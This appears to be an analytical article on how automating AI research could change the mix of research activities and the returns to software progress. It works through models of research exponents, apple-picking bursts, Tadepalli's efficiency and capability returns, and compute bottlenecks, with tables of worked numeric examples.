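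A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the fraction of work done by AI does not capture how AI changes the work a company does. In a hypothetical laboratory, staff divide their time equally between kernels and architecture and run the same number of trials in each. Agents then take over all the kernel work and run ten times as many kernel trials as before, while the number of architecture trials stays the same. AI now does half of the research, weighted by the original staff time, but the kernel share of trials has risen from 50% to 91%.

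### Judgement about experiments

The strength of the tilt also depends on whether humans remain better than AI at choosing experiments. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Other measurements, though, show fast progress on long or loosely defined work.

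| Work | What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic | Claude succeeds without corrections | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation at Anthropic | Claude's choice beats the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours at OpenAI | Agents finish without human help | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
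| Research tasks of 4–8 hours at OpenAI | Agents finish without human help | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

The hours in the table are the time a person would need. At OpenAI, agents are improving faster on the longer tasks. They succeeded 57% as often on longer tasks as on shorter ones in March, and 76% as often in October. Longer tasks usually contain more decisions that nobody has specified in advance, though they are not necessarily harder to score.

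The next-step figures come closest to measuring research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed Claude only the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude's or the researcher's next step was better.

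Because Anthropic chose moments when the human had made a poor choice, the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. The improvement over five months is more informative, but the judge was also a Claude model and may share the preferences of the models it judged.

That improvement is evidence against a lasting tilt. If slow research mainly needs good judgement about experiments, AI is starting to supply some of what it needs. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

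Skill at choosing experiments for a given problem is easier to test than skill at choosing the problem. OpenAI's researchers still set the company's priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement, and suggests that doing so might take a new idea on the scale of the Transformer.

Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without making breakthroughs. Breakthroughs are years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude already does this sort of work well. If the argument is right, people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while AI did the rest. Every research activity would then still need a little human work, and that need alone would not be a reason to expect AI to automate kernel work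 before architecture research.

### The wait for results

Even if AI were equally good at every kind of research, it would speed up some kinds more than others, because some spend more time running experiments, and having AI design an experiment doesn't make it run faster. In a hypothetical example, a kernel project needs 10 hours of coding and 1 hour of trials, while an architecture project needs 10 hours of coding and 40 hours of trials. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the kernel project falls from 11 hours to 2, which is 5.5 times as fast. The architecture project falls from 50 hours to 41, which is only about 1.2 times as fast, although AI has automated the same work in both.

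Better judgement reduces this difference. Suppose AI also chooses trials so well that both projects need only half the trial time. The kernel project then takes 1.5 hours and the architecture project takes 21, so they are about 7.3 and 2.4 times as fast as without AI. Kernel research still speeds up more, but the ratio between the two speedups falls from 4.5 to 3.1.

The tests of AI research skill mostly leave out the slowest trials. Anthropic's speed test and the agents' successful work on weak supervision both used small models. A full training run for a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In three months, a single chip could complete about 26,000 of the five-minute trials in Karpathy's project. OpenAI's 79% result shows that agents can help monitor long runs, but monitoring a run is much easier than deciding what to train and judging, months later,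 whether the decision was right.

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much long training runs would slow progress. More efficient training would shorten the wait for a model of a given capability. Developers could also avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, which would shift research further towards work that gives quick results.

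## How could automation of cheap, fast experiments move the aggregate exponent?

If AI speeds up cheap, quick research more than the rest, software will improve faster, at least for a while. The effect on the aggregate exponent is harder to predict, because the exponent relates progress to research input, and automation changes both.

Forecasts usually hold r constant, so a change in r could matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI automated all AI research and no other bottleneck emerged.

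### A worked example with two activities

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory does two kinds of research, and their gains multiply. Fast-feedback research has an exponent of 0.5 and slow research has an exponent of 1.0. The example measures growth in log points, meaning the rise in a quantity's natural logarithm. Input to each activity grows by 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3-fold, which is close to the recent growth of staff at leading laboratories. Software efficiency therefore grows by

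0.5 × 0.85 + 1.0 × 0.85 = 1.275 log points a year

Dividing 1.275 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.5, the sum of the two exponents.

AI then automates the fast research, and input to it starts growing by 2.0 log points a year, or about 7.4-fold. Slow research still depends on people, so its input continues to grow by 0.85. Once growth settles, software efficiency grows by

0.5 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 0.85 = 1.85 log points a year

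Software now improves 6.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, although neither activity's exponent has changed. The measured r depends on what an analyst counts as research input.

| What the analyst counts | Growth of input (log points a year) | Measured r |
|---|---|---|
| All research input, before automation | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| Staff and AI labour added together, after automation | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Staff only, after automation | 0.85 | 2.18 |
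| Both activities, weighted by their exponents, after automation | 1.23 | 1.50 |

When the analyst adds staff and AI labour together, fast research soon dominates the total. If the two inputs start out equal, fast research makes up 91% of the total after two years, so the total grows at nearly 2.0. When the analyst counts only staff, they attribute AI's work to people. Only the weighted index recovers the true value, and to build it the analyst must know the separate exponents in advance.

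When gains multiply, acceleration is self-sustaining only if the exponents of the automated activities add up to more than one, so neither 0.93 nor 2.18 is enough to show whether progress will fizzle out or explode. The sum is 0.5 when only fast research is automated, so growth slows if chips and staff stay fixed. Automating both activities raises the sum to 1.5, and growth accelerates.

Counting AI labour also makes r harder to measure. In the example, AI labour grows by 2.0 log points a year, of which 1.85 comes from better software and 0.15 from additional chips. If the number of chips were fixed, AI labour would grow exactly as fast as software efficiency. An analyst who counted almost only AI labour would then measure an r of about 1, whatever the true exponents were. Most studies estimate r from the ratio of growth rates, which would no longer show whether the true value was above or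 below the threshold.

Growth also takes time to settle. If the fast activity has a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.8, its growth rate takes about 18 months to move halfway from the old rate to the new one. Doubling both parameters leaves the exponent at 0.5 but halves the delay.

### Forces that raise the exponent

The example keeps each activity's exponent constant, but automation could change the exponents too. One way it could raise them is through a burst of progress from easily tested ideas that people never had time to try. Karpathy's agent, for instance, found 20 improvements to training code that he had already worked on by hand.

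Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such ideas to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. AI agents can reach only the low ones, but pick them more cheaply. Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach, and let x_H and x_A be spending on people and on agents. The rates at which a dollar finds unpicked apples are h for people and a for agents. Then

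share of apples left = q · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − q) · e^(−h·x_H)

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and search ten times as efficiently per dollar as people. The best plan is to spend only on agents until a dollar spent on people would find as many apples, then switch to people. By then, agents have picked eight ninths of the apples they can reach, or 44% of the whole tree. People alone would have needed 2.7 times as much money to pick as many. But if the same amount were spent on agents again, they would pick only another 5% of the tree.

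The returns to a given generation of agents therefore start high and fall towards zero. An analyst who counts only staff would see r rise during this burst of progress and then fall back. A more capable generation can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, which starts another burst. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because companies release new models so often.

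The size of each burst depends on the tree's ratio of low apples to high ones, not on its total number of apples, because a lab will already have spread its staff so that human returns are roughly equal across trees. Cunningham and Shetty draw initial training as a tree with most of its apples near the top, since testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better at prompting and scaffolding, where trying an idea costs little.

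The best-documented example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, competitors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. They credited AI systems with helping on four recent records. Two of the AI contributions reduced training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, whereas Muon, a method people invented for adjusting the model during training, reduced it by 21%.

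METR (2026) used the same competition to estimate each agent's expenditure horizon, which is the amount worth spending on the agent before people become the better investment. The Decoder reports that these horizons reached only the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the project. Each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, so a horizon of $2,500 corresponds to an improvement of about 1%. However, METR tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the model predicts a new burst whenever agents improve.

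A burst could also lead to further progress. In an extended version of the model, the next generation's reach depends on how many apples people and agents have picked so far. Without further human work, progress sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the current reach that picking them raises the next generation's reach by more than the last increase. That depends on how many ideas are slightly too hard for today's agents, and past gains from easy ideas are weak evidence about that number.

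Spillovers can also raise the aggregate exponent. Faster kernels and better management of a company's chips make nearly every experiment cheaper, including those that people design. Cunningham and Shetty cite a scheduling rule from Google's AlphaEvolve agent that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. This gain is small, but it can benefit many research activities at once.

In the two-activity example, if each doubling of efficiency in fast research adds half a doubling to the effective input of slow research, this spillover raises r from 1.5 to 1.75 with a constant mix. The effect on growth can be much larger. If AI has automated only fast research and the number of chips is fixed, software growth settles at 1.7 log points a year without the spillover and 3.4 with it.

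Even so, the spillover raises the strength of the automated loop only from 0.5 to 0.75, which is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The loop would reach that threshold only if each doubling in fast research also doubled the effective input to slow research. That is unlikely, because cheaper trials do not give researchers more time to think.

### Forces that lower the exponent

Automation brings forward the gains from fast research without adding to them. Suppose fast research can make software at most eight times as efficient as it is now. The laboratory would reach that limit in 4.9 years at the old pace, but reaches it in 2.1 years at the new one. From then on, software grows by 0.85 log points a year, a third less than before AI automated anything. An analyst who counts only staff would measure an r of 2.18 before the limit and 1.0 after it.

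Real limits probably take effect more gradually. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this with a "recursive reproduction number", which is the boost that a small improvement in AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above one, and fades if it is below one. In the simple case where AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to software efficiency, the reproduction number equals r.

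In Burtsev's main example, the rate at which research gets harder is inversely proportional to the distance left before the limit. If the boost stays the same, a reproduction number that starts at 2 falls to 1 when research has covered half the distance. Self-amplifying progress can therefore end well before the limit, although a major scientific advance could move the limit further away.

Duplication among agents also lowers returns. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that a factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process, but two research teams that do the same work produce the same idea, and the second copy adds little value. Trammell argues that models of technological development have left out the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work.

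The duplication parameter λ captures part of this problem, but its historical value is for human researchers. Thousands of copies of one AI model may duplicate one another's work more than humans do, because they tend to produce similar ideas, or less, because they can share every result immediately. If automation lowered λ for fast research from 0.4 to 0.2, with β still at 0.8, that activity's exponent would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Software would then grow by 1.35 log points a year, barely more than the 1.275 before automation, even though input to fast research was growing more than twice as quickly.

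Assuming a constant λ may be too optimistic. With λ at 0.4, a thousandfold increase in agents makes research about 16 times as fast, and adding more agents always speeds it up further. But if a problem can be divided into only a limited number of useful parts, the pace stops rising beyond some number of agents, and λ is effectively zero.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this limit is far tighter for some kinds of research than for others. Agents can work in parallel to tune settings, test changes at several scales and optimise code. But new architectures and theoretical insights require reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so adding agents doesn't help, though faster thinking does. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could complete a year of such reasoning in under four days. The argument is theoretical, but if it is correct, duplication is a smaller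 problem for fast-feedback research than for the slow research that AI has yet to automate.

The last downward force is that slow activities become a bottleneck. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, analyses a research budget spent on many tasks, none of which researchers can skip. Progress per dollar depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress. A 1% improvement in AI at the tasks it already performs raises the immediate pace of progress by only s%, where s is the fraction of the research budget spent on machines. This fraction falls as AI gets better at a fixed set of tasks.

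The figures below come from applying Jones's formula to invented values. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another. "Cost advantage" is how much more output a dollar buys from AI than from people on the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks AI performs | AI's cost advantage | Progress per dollar, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
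| 50% | 100-fold | 3.3 times |
| 50% | Unlimited | 4 times |
| 90% | 100-fold | 28 times |
| 90% | Unlimited | 100 times |

When AI performs half the tasks at a 100-fold advantage, machines account for only 9% of spending, and making AI another 1% better speeds up progress by about 0.09%. Giving AI more kinds of work speeds up progress far more than making it better at the same work. Automating only cheap, fast experiments would therefore soon add little, unless it also helped AI learn to do slow research.

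### Tadepalli's efficiency and capability returns

The closest published result to the two-activity example is Tadepalli's model, in which AI gradually takes over research tasks from people. The numbers of people and chips are fixed. As software efficiency A rises, two things change:

AI labour = c · A^η

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

The constant c depends on the number of chips. η describes how quickly the chips' research output on automated tasks rises, and μ describes how quickly the human-only share shrinks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1, and together they produce research output, which drives progress through the usual law of motion.

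Research output has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour. It also cannot exceed

human labour / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

however much AI labour there is. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, research output can then be at most about 5.9 times what the people would produce alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

In the long run, whichever limit rises more slowly controls progress. Each has its own return:

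efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion happens only if the efficiency returns and the capability returns are both above one. If only the efficiency returns are above one, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks still left to humans hold back research. If only the capability returns are above one, AI can do more and more tasks, but there is too little AI labour to do them all well.

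Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is for efficiency returns. The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which the model holds fixed.

The next step converts time horizons into a share of research. Among METR's tasks with measured human times, long tasks become rarer at a rate that implies an index of 1.31. Under this assumption, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With staff growth of 0.86 log points a year,

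capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The unrounded inputs give 3.45. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
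| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns were above one in 49% of the simulations, only the capability returns were in 37%, and only the efficiency returns were in 7%. The efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80%. Tadepalli does not treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of weak published evidence.

Efficiency and capability do not correspond to the five research activities. Efficiency includes anything that makes AI cheaper or better at tasks it can already do, so kernels, architecture, data and post-training can all contribute to it. Most of these activities can also make AI capable of new tasks. The model therefore cannot show how a change in the research mix would affect the returns to either efficiency or capability.

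If the efficiency returns fell by only about 6%, they would equal one and an explosion would no longer occur at the baseline values. This could happen if researchers exhausted the easy ways to make models more efficient. A temporary burst would not permanently raise the returns, because the explosion condition describes the long run.

The capability figure of 3.45 is uncertain because the index of 1.31 behind it depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks over one hour gives 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4.

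METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, so they resemble fast-feedback research more than slow research. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of length, regardless of how easy the results are to check. If the time horizon for slow, hard-to-score research took more than about 15 months to double, and the other inputs stayed at their baseline values, the capability returns for that research would fall below one. Nobody has measured the time horizon for such research separately.

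### The time between rounds of research

The speed of the feedback loop also depends on how long one trip around it takes, which Ord calls the generation time. This ranges from seconds for scaffolding to months for initial training and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

Shorter rounds do not necessarily lead to a vertical asymptote. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, so software cannot become infinitely efficient by any fixed date, no matter how much each round improves it.

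Ord thinks the time each round of software improvement takes will probably reach a minimum. If each round makes software 50% more efficient and takes a year, software improves 1.5-fold a year. If rounds shorten to a minimum of three months, it improves about fivefold a year and then stops accelerating. Ord therefore thinks steady progress at human speed could plausibly give way to a period of acceleration, then to steady progress at machine speed, and eventually to a plateau. An exponent estimated while rounds were getting shorter would overstate how long the acceleration could last.

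Quick trials shorten the loop only if developers can use the results quickly. Engineers can install a faster kernel for running models soon after testing it, and every AI researcher running on those chips benefits. A five-minute trial may reveal a better way to train models from scratch, but that discovery makes AI a better researcher only after the company trains the next model.

In Burtsev's model, this delay limits the benefit of running more experiments. Even with very high research throughput, the lead created by an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow at most fourfold a year. The delay affects how fast progress amplifies itself, but not whether it does.

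### Would laboratories move research back?

A laboratory has little reason to keep optimising kernels after the gains have run out. It could move its staff and chips back to slow research, which might restore the old exponent.

Cunningham and Shetty's model supports this objection. Once agents have picked most of the apples they can reach, the laboratory goes back to spending on people, and each dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining apples as before. The exponent for human research recovers more gradually. When Cunningham and Shetty combine their model with the standard law of motion, a burst of agent-led research equal to a tenth of all past human research leaves that exponent about 9% below its old value, and the gap then closes as human research accumulates.

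If fast research runs short of ideas only temporarily, as kernel research does between new chips and architectures, r in the two-activity example also returns to its old value of 1.5 once the mix settles.

If fast research has reached a permanent limit, moving people cannot restore its contribution to growth. Suppose half the laboratory's staff still work on fast research. Moving them all to slow research doubles the input to slow research and eventually doubles software efficiency, a one-time gain equal to about ten months of progress at the new rate. After that, software efficiency grows by 0.85 log points a year and r is 1.0, the exponent of slow research alone.

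Moving people also cannot remove a bottleneck that exists even when they are allocated optimally. Tadepalli and Benjamin Jones both assume that the laboratory allocates its resources optimally, and slow tasks still limit progress in their models. In Tadepalli's model, when AI labour is abundant, everyone works on the tasks that AI cannot do. If those are half of all tasks, each gets twice as much human labour as it would if people had to cover every task. Nobody is then left to move, and additional AI labour cannot do the remaining tasks.

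If AI learns to do slow research too, the laboratory can reassign AI labour as well as people. In the example, the automated exponents sum to 1.5 while fast research still produces gains, so progress accelerates. If fast research then reaches its limit, the sum falls to 1.0. With a fixed number of chips, software would then stop accelerating and improve at a constant rate, even though AI did all the research.

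## How does a fixed supply of computing power change the mix and its returns?

Automation supplies research labour, but most ideas also need testing on chips. Even if AI systems did every research task, a laboratory could run only as many experiments as its chips allowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

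AI researchers run on chips that are then unavailable for experiments. The only chips in Tadepalli's model are those that run AI researchers, so a laboratory could meet the model's two conditions for an explosion and still lack the chips to test its ideas.

Scarce chips change the relative cost of different kinds of research, even if AI is equally good at all of them. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour, and automation cuts the cost of labour from $100 an hour to $1.

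| | Kernel project | Architecture project |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Experiment compute | 10 chip-hours | 10,000 chip-hours |
| Cost before automation | $10,020 | $30,000 |
| Cost after automation | $120 | $20,100 |

The architecture project's 10,000 chip-hours are enough for about 35 trials of the size Hugging Face used for SmolLM3. The project costs three times as much as the kernel project before automation and 168 times as much afterwards, although AI has taken over the same work in both. A laboratory that compares gains per dollar will therefore do more kernel research. If demand for AI researchers also raises the price of chips, the cost gap widens further.

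### Can labour replace experiment compute?

A laboratory that is short of chips can design experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models first and drop the weak ones early. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour can replace compute in this way. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

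Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above one, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements when σ is below one. If σ is zero, research uses them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

The usual formula combines experiment compute, K, and research labour, E, into research effort, F:

F = [ε · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−ε) · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

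If K and E both start at 1, ε is the initial share of research spending that goes to compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^ε · E^(1−ε).

The next table applies the formula to a laboratory that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute. Its labour grows 1,000-fold while its experiment compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort, compared with the start | Gain from a further 1% of labour |
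|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.33% |
| 2 | 126 times | 0.94% |

At the start, increasing labour by 1% raises research effort by about 0.33% in all three cases. σ determines whether that gain later shrinks, holds steady or grows. It is therefore hard to predict the effect of a huge increase in AI labour from the effects of small changes in staffing today.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They tested how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

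Their baseline version measures compute in arithmetic operations and gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Their alternative counts near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs as large as those of the company's leading models that its research compute could support, and gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two inputs therefore appear to be strong substitutes in one version and nearly perfect complements in the other, even though both versions cover the same companies and years.

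The two versions give different values of σ because computing got cheaper while leading models got much larger. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls tenfold, the largest training run grows 1,000-fold and laboratories give each researcher 100 times as much compute. In raw compute, the amount per researcher rises 100-fold while the price relative to wages falls tenfold, so σ is log 100 / log 10, or 2. But a near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. If we count experiments instead, σ is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5.

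The right measure of compute depends on whether researchers need larger trials as leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the baseline version. But if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the adjustment changed it enormously.

Neither estimate is firm. When Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, the baseline σ falls to 1.49. When they calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply complements. The alternative version's estimate stays at or below zero in both tests.

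The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a ratio of nine to one, though it may be based on a broader definition of experiments. An error of the same proportion in every year would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would. This would most affect the alternative version, in which assuming a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

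These estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether an explosion could happen with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above one, an explosion requires r > 1, as before. If σ is below one, research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

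Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ho and Whitfill's adjustment

Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for computing power uses the intermediate case, in which σ is one. Research effort is then K^ε · E^(1−ε). If compute is fixed and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, the law of motion becomes

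growth rate of A = constant × A^((1−ε)λ − β)

Growth accelerates if (1−ε)λ > β, or equivalently if (1−ε)r > 1. The effective return to labour is therefore r multiplied by labour's share of research spending, 1−ε.

Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute was 59% of the two combined. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff and includes equity pay and a broader set of research costs. The average of the two figures is 67%.

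Multiplying by the remaining third lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. The estimate for reinforcement learning also falls below one. The 90% interval for language models becomes roughly 0.36 to 1.07, so only its upper end is still above the threshold of one.

Ho and Whitfill also made a separate estimate of r from OpenAI's own growth since late 2022, using these inputs:

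| Input | Growth in log points a year | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Training efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 log points a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an exponent r of 0.96, slightly below one even when labour and compute grow together. With compute fixed, the exponent falls to 0.32, so doubling AI labour would make software only about 25% more efficient.

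In this calculation, compute accounts for about three quarters of the growth in research effort. Counting only staff would raise r to 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

The conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the inputs. If compute's share is 59%, the language-model estimate falls to 0.78 instead of 0.63, and it would stay above one only if the share were below 47%. The rate of software progress is more uncertain. Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold a year would double the estimate based on OpenAI's growth, but the effective return would still be only about 0.66.

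The assumption that σ equals one matters more. The share of spending measures what a little more labour would add today, provided that the company divides its budget efficiently. Applying the same share after a 1,000-fold increase in labour assumes that this gain stays constant. The effective return eventually rises back to the full r if Whitfill and Wu's baseline is right, but falls towards zero if their alternative is right.

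Whitfill, who worked on both of these analyses, and Tom Cunningham write in a July note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A single share for compute also hides differences between research activities. In the earlier two-activity example, fast-feedback research has an exponent of 0.5 and slow research has an exponent of 1.0. Suppose compute accounts for 10% of the cost of fast research and 80% of the cost of slow research. If AI labour grows equally quickly in both while compute stays fixed, the effective return is

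0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.65

Before, fast research produced a third of the progress. Now it produces 69%, even though AI is equally good at both activities.

Moving chips between the activities would hardly help, because with these numbers the best split already gives slow research 94% of the experiment compute. If labour could not replace compute in slow research at all, the return would be 0.45, all of it from fast research.

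### Gains that came from larger training runs

A fixed supply of chips also limits the size of the final training run, which reduces the benefit of improvements that help more at larger scale. The Transformer, for example, has become more valuable since 2017 partly because developers trained larger models, and that part of the gain needed no further research.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of algorithms (A). If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until T grows. A laboratory without enough compute would therefore gain little from a sudden leap in the quality of its algorithms.

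Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Larger training runs may have produced or made possible some of the gains that these estimates attribute to research. If so, r would be lower than these estimates when hardware is fixed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that scaling up an otherwise unchanged series of models raised their measured efficiency relative to LSTMs by about 63% a year. That is 0.49 log points, or 44% of the 1.1 log points a year in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. By a rough calculation, subtracting this gain would lower Ho and Whitfill's r from 0.96 to 0.53, and the effective return with fixed compute from 0.32 to about 0.18. Davidson and Houlden's correction for the same problem, based on image recognition, also removes 44%. The exact match is a coincidence, and the 63% depends on a long extrapolation.

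The loss would fall mainly on architecture and training methods, where most of the known scale-dependent gains occurred. Post-training might lose too if its gains grow with model size. Data filtering could lose less, because it seems to help small models more than large ones.

Scarce compute would push research towards kernels, because a faster kernel saves time at any scale and lets the same chips perform more training operations. But if hardware also stopped changing, kernel engineers would lose the easy gains that come with new chips and larger clusters.

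Research has historically favoured methods that work well at large scale, perhaps because computing power was growing. Laboratories that expected to train larger models had good reason to look for such methods, and little reason to look for methods they could neither use nor test. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement may still be feasible, but only if research shifts in this direction. Past data can't show how high the returns to that research would be, because leading laboratories have done little of it.

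### Ways around the shortage

Better software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a training run takes half as many operations to reach a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many trials at that level. Whether this relieves the shortage depends on how the laboratory uses the freed computing power. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve research runs and final training runs equally. If the laboratory trains a more capable leading model, and its trials have to keep up with that model, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

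The adjustment can be extended to cover partial relief. Let p be the number of doublings in useful trials that come from each doubling of software efficiency. The effective return is then

r · (1 − ε + ε·p)

When p is zero, this gives Ho and Whitfill's result, and when p is one, the compute shortage doesn't reduce r at all. Nobody has measured p, but with compute's share at 67%, the language-model estimate of 1.89 stays above the threshold if p is more than about 0.3, and the computer vision estimate of 1.26 does if p is more than about 0.7.

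Reducing the compute that experiments need most helps architecture research, data research and large-scale reinforcement learning, because these use the most compute per trial. This offsets the shift towards research that uses less compute, such as kernel research. Kernel research produces some of the compute savings, so a shift towards it could partly correct itself.

Small trials can also stand in for large ones. If results at a thousandth of full size hold at full size, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments with the same computing power. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. It raises the limit on research effort once, and AI labour then grows until it meets the new limit. Small trials would keep relieving the shortage of computing power only if predictions from them kept improving as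 AI improved. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that further research could plausibly improve these methods.

Better prediction reduces the computing power that architecture and data research needs, which again offsets the tilt between activities. Within architecture research, however, it favours changes that already show a benefit in small models. An improvement that depends on scale may show almost no benefit in small models, so a laboratory that relies on small trials could miss an architecture as important as the Transformer.

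Choosing better experiments has a similar effect, which has been measured directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, including choosing training data, training language models and fine-tuning them. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

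The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled every three months. At that rate, efficiency would grow 16-fold in a year, compared with 3.7-fold annual growth in OpenAI's spending on compute. If the trend held for large experiments too, better choices could more than make up for the lost growth in chips.

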